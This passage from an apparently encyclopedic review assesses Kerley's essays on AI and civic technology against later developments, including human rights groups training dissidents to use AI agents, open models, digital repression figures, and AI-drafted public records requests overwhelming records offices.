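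4. **What part should it play in design?** Some groups can adapt an existing model. Others can contribute more by collecting data about people and places that commercial systems represent badly.

These questions are useful, particularly the first, because the answer can be "nowhere". Kerley also recommends learning from failures and cites an online "graveyard" of abandoned civic technology projects.

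The other two essays describe uses she thinks are promising. Fernanda Campagnucci writes about Open Knowledge Brasil, which makes municipal gazettes machine-readable so watchdogs can search them. Carl Miller writes about software that helps large groups of citizens deliberate, and argues that it will achieve little unless political changes give their conclusions some weight.

Kerley ends by contrasting these efforts with China's centralised use of data, the subject of Weber's later report. She writes that a democratic response will "necessarily be pluralistic", meaning that it will grow out of many separate grassroots projects. This is appealing as a statement of values, and one government or company would find it harder to capture a variety of projects. But "necessarily" is too strong. Small projects often run out of money, as noted in the 2023 report, and may need some centralisation to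 survive. Kerley herself raises the possibility of a shared clearinghouse for AI projects.

Neither text seems to have attracted published criticism. The Living Library's notice of the 2024 collection only repeats its summary. The launch events were also friendly. One of the two commenters in 2023, Natalia Carfi of the Open Data Charter, is quoted in the report. For 2024, NED's page on the collection lists two of its authors and a NED colleague as the speakers, with Kerley as moderator. Later developments are therefore a better test of her ideas than reviews.

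### The forecast about agents

In the 2024 essay, Kerley predicted that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, could partly automate slow work such as filing freedom of information requests. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein describes how the Human Rights Foundation began training dissidents to use agents after OpenClaw, a customisable personal agent, became popular in January 2026. He writes that dissidents can now produce complex projects for ten or a hundred dollars instead of ten thousand or more.

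Gladstein also sides with supporters of open models. Companies can read what activists type into commercial systems and can cut off their access, so he thinks human rights groups need models they can run themselves or use on protected servers. Since May, the Human Rights Foundation has offered a model in a sealed computing environment whose operator cannot read the conversations. This is a serious answer to Kerley's question about security, but Gladstein does not address her worry that open models also help malicious users. He is promoting his own organisation's programme and does not say how many activists it trained or how many campaigns it changed.

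Other evidence suggests that adoption has been slow. The Ash Center's *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025) warned that movements' hesitation might be widening the gap with their opponents. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Human rights activists look to harness AI for the greater good* that activists at a recent hackathon were still struggling with mistrust of AI while building tools with it. The 2023 report had anticipated some of this reluctance among groups that care about rights.

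In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) count 91 countries with above-average digital repression in 2025, up from 86 in 2021, even though the average itself had risen. They consider AI a big factor, partly because falling costs let poorer states use it, but the count also covers internet shutdowns and censorship and can't isolate AI's share. They argue that the same technologies help citizens resist, but their examples from Nepal and Bangladesh are of young protesters with smartphones and social media accounts, and provide little evidence about AI agents.

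Kerley's specific example has held up well. In October 2026 Peter Beckett, in *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, described an agent he was building to request documents from the European Commission, whose delays had frustrated him. In the United States, the researcher David Cuillier concluded that AI had written all or part of at least 29 percent of the requests that the Department of Education received in July 2026, up from almost none before 2025. That figure comes from an MIT Technology Review investigation, which Newsroom America summarised in *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026). It measures only AI drafting, not whether an agent handled the whole request.

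The results are less democratic than she hoped. Companies that turn public records into sales leads are among the heaviest users. Two of them each send about 180,000 requests a year, and a third claims to send 10,000 a day. The clerk of Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, complained that answering such companies was like doing unpaid research for them. Some states have responded with laws that make requests easier to refuse, which could also hurt journalists and watchdogs.

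Easier filing has not brought quick answers either. Adam Marshall reports in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that the federal backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request. AI is not the only cause, since Marshall says delays are a long-standing problem that has become dire under the second Trump administration. But while AI agents can write requests in seconds, they can't make an office answer them, and a company with thousands of agents can fill the queue ahead of a small watchdog group.
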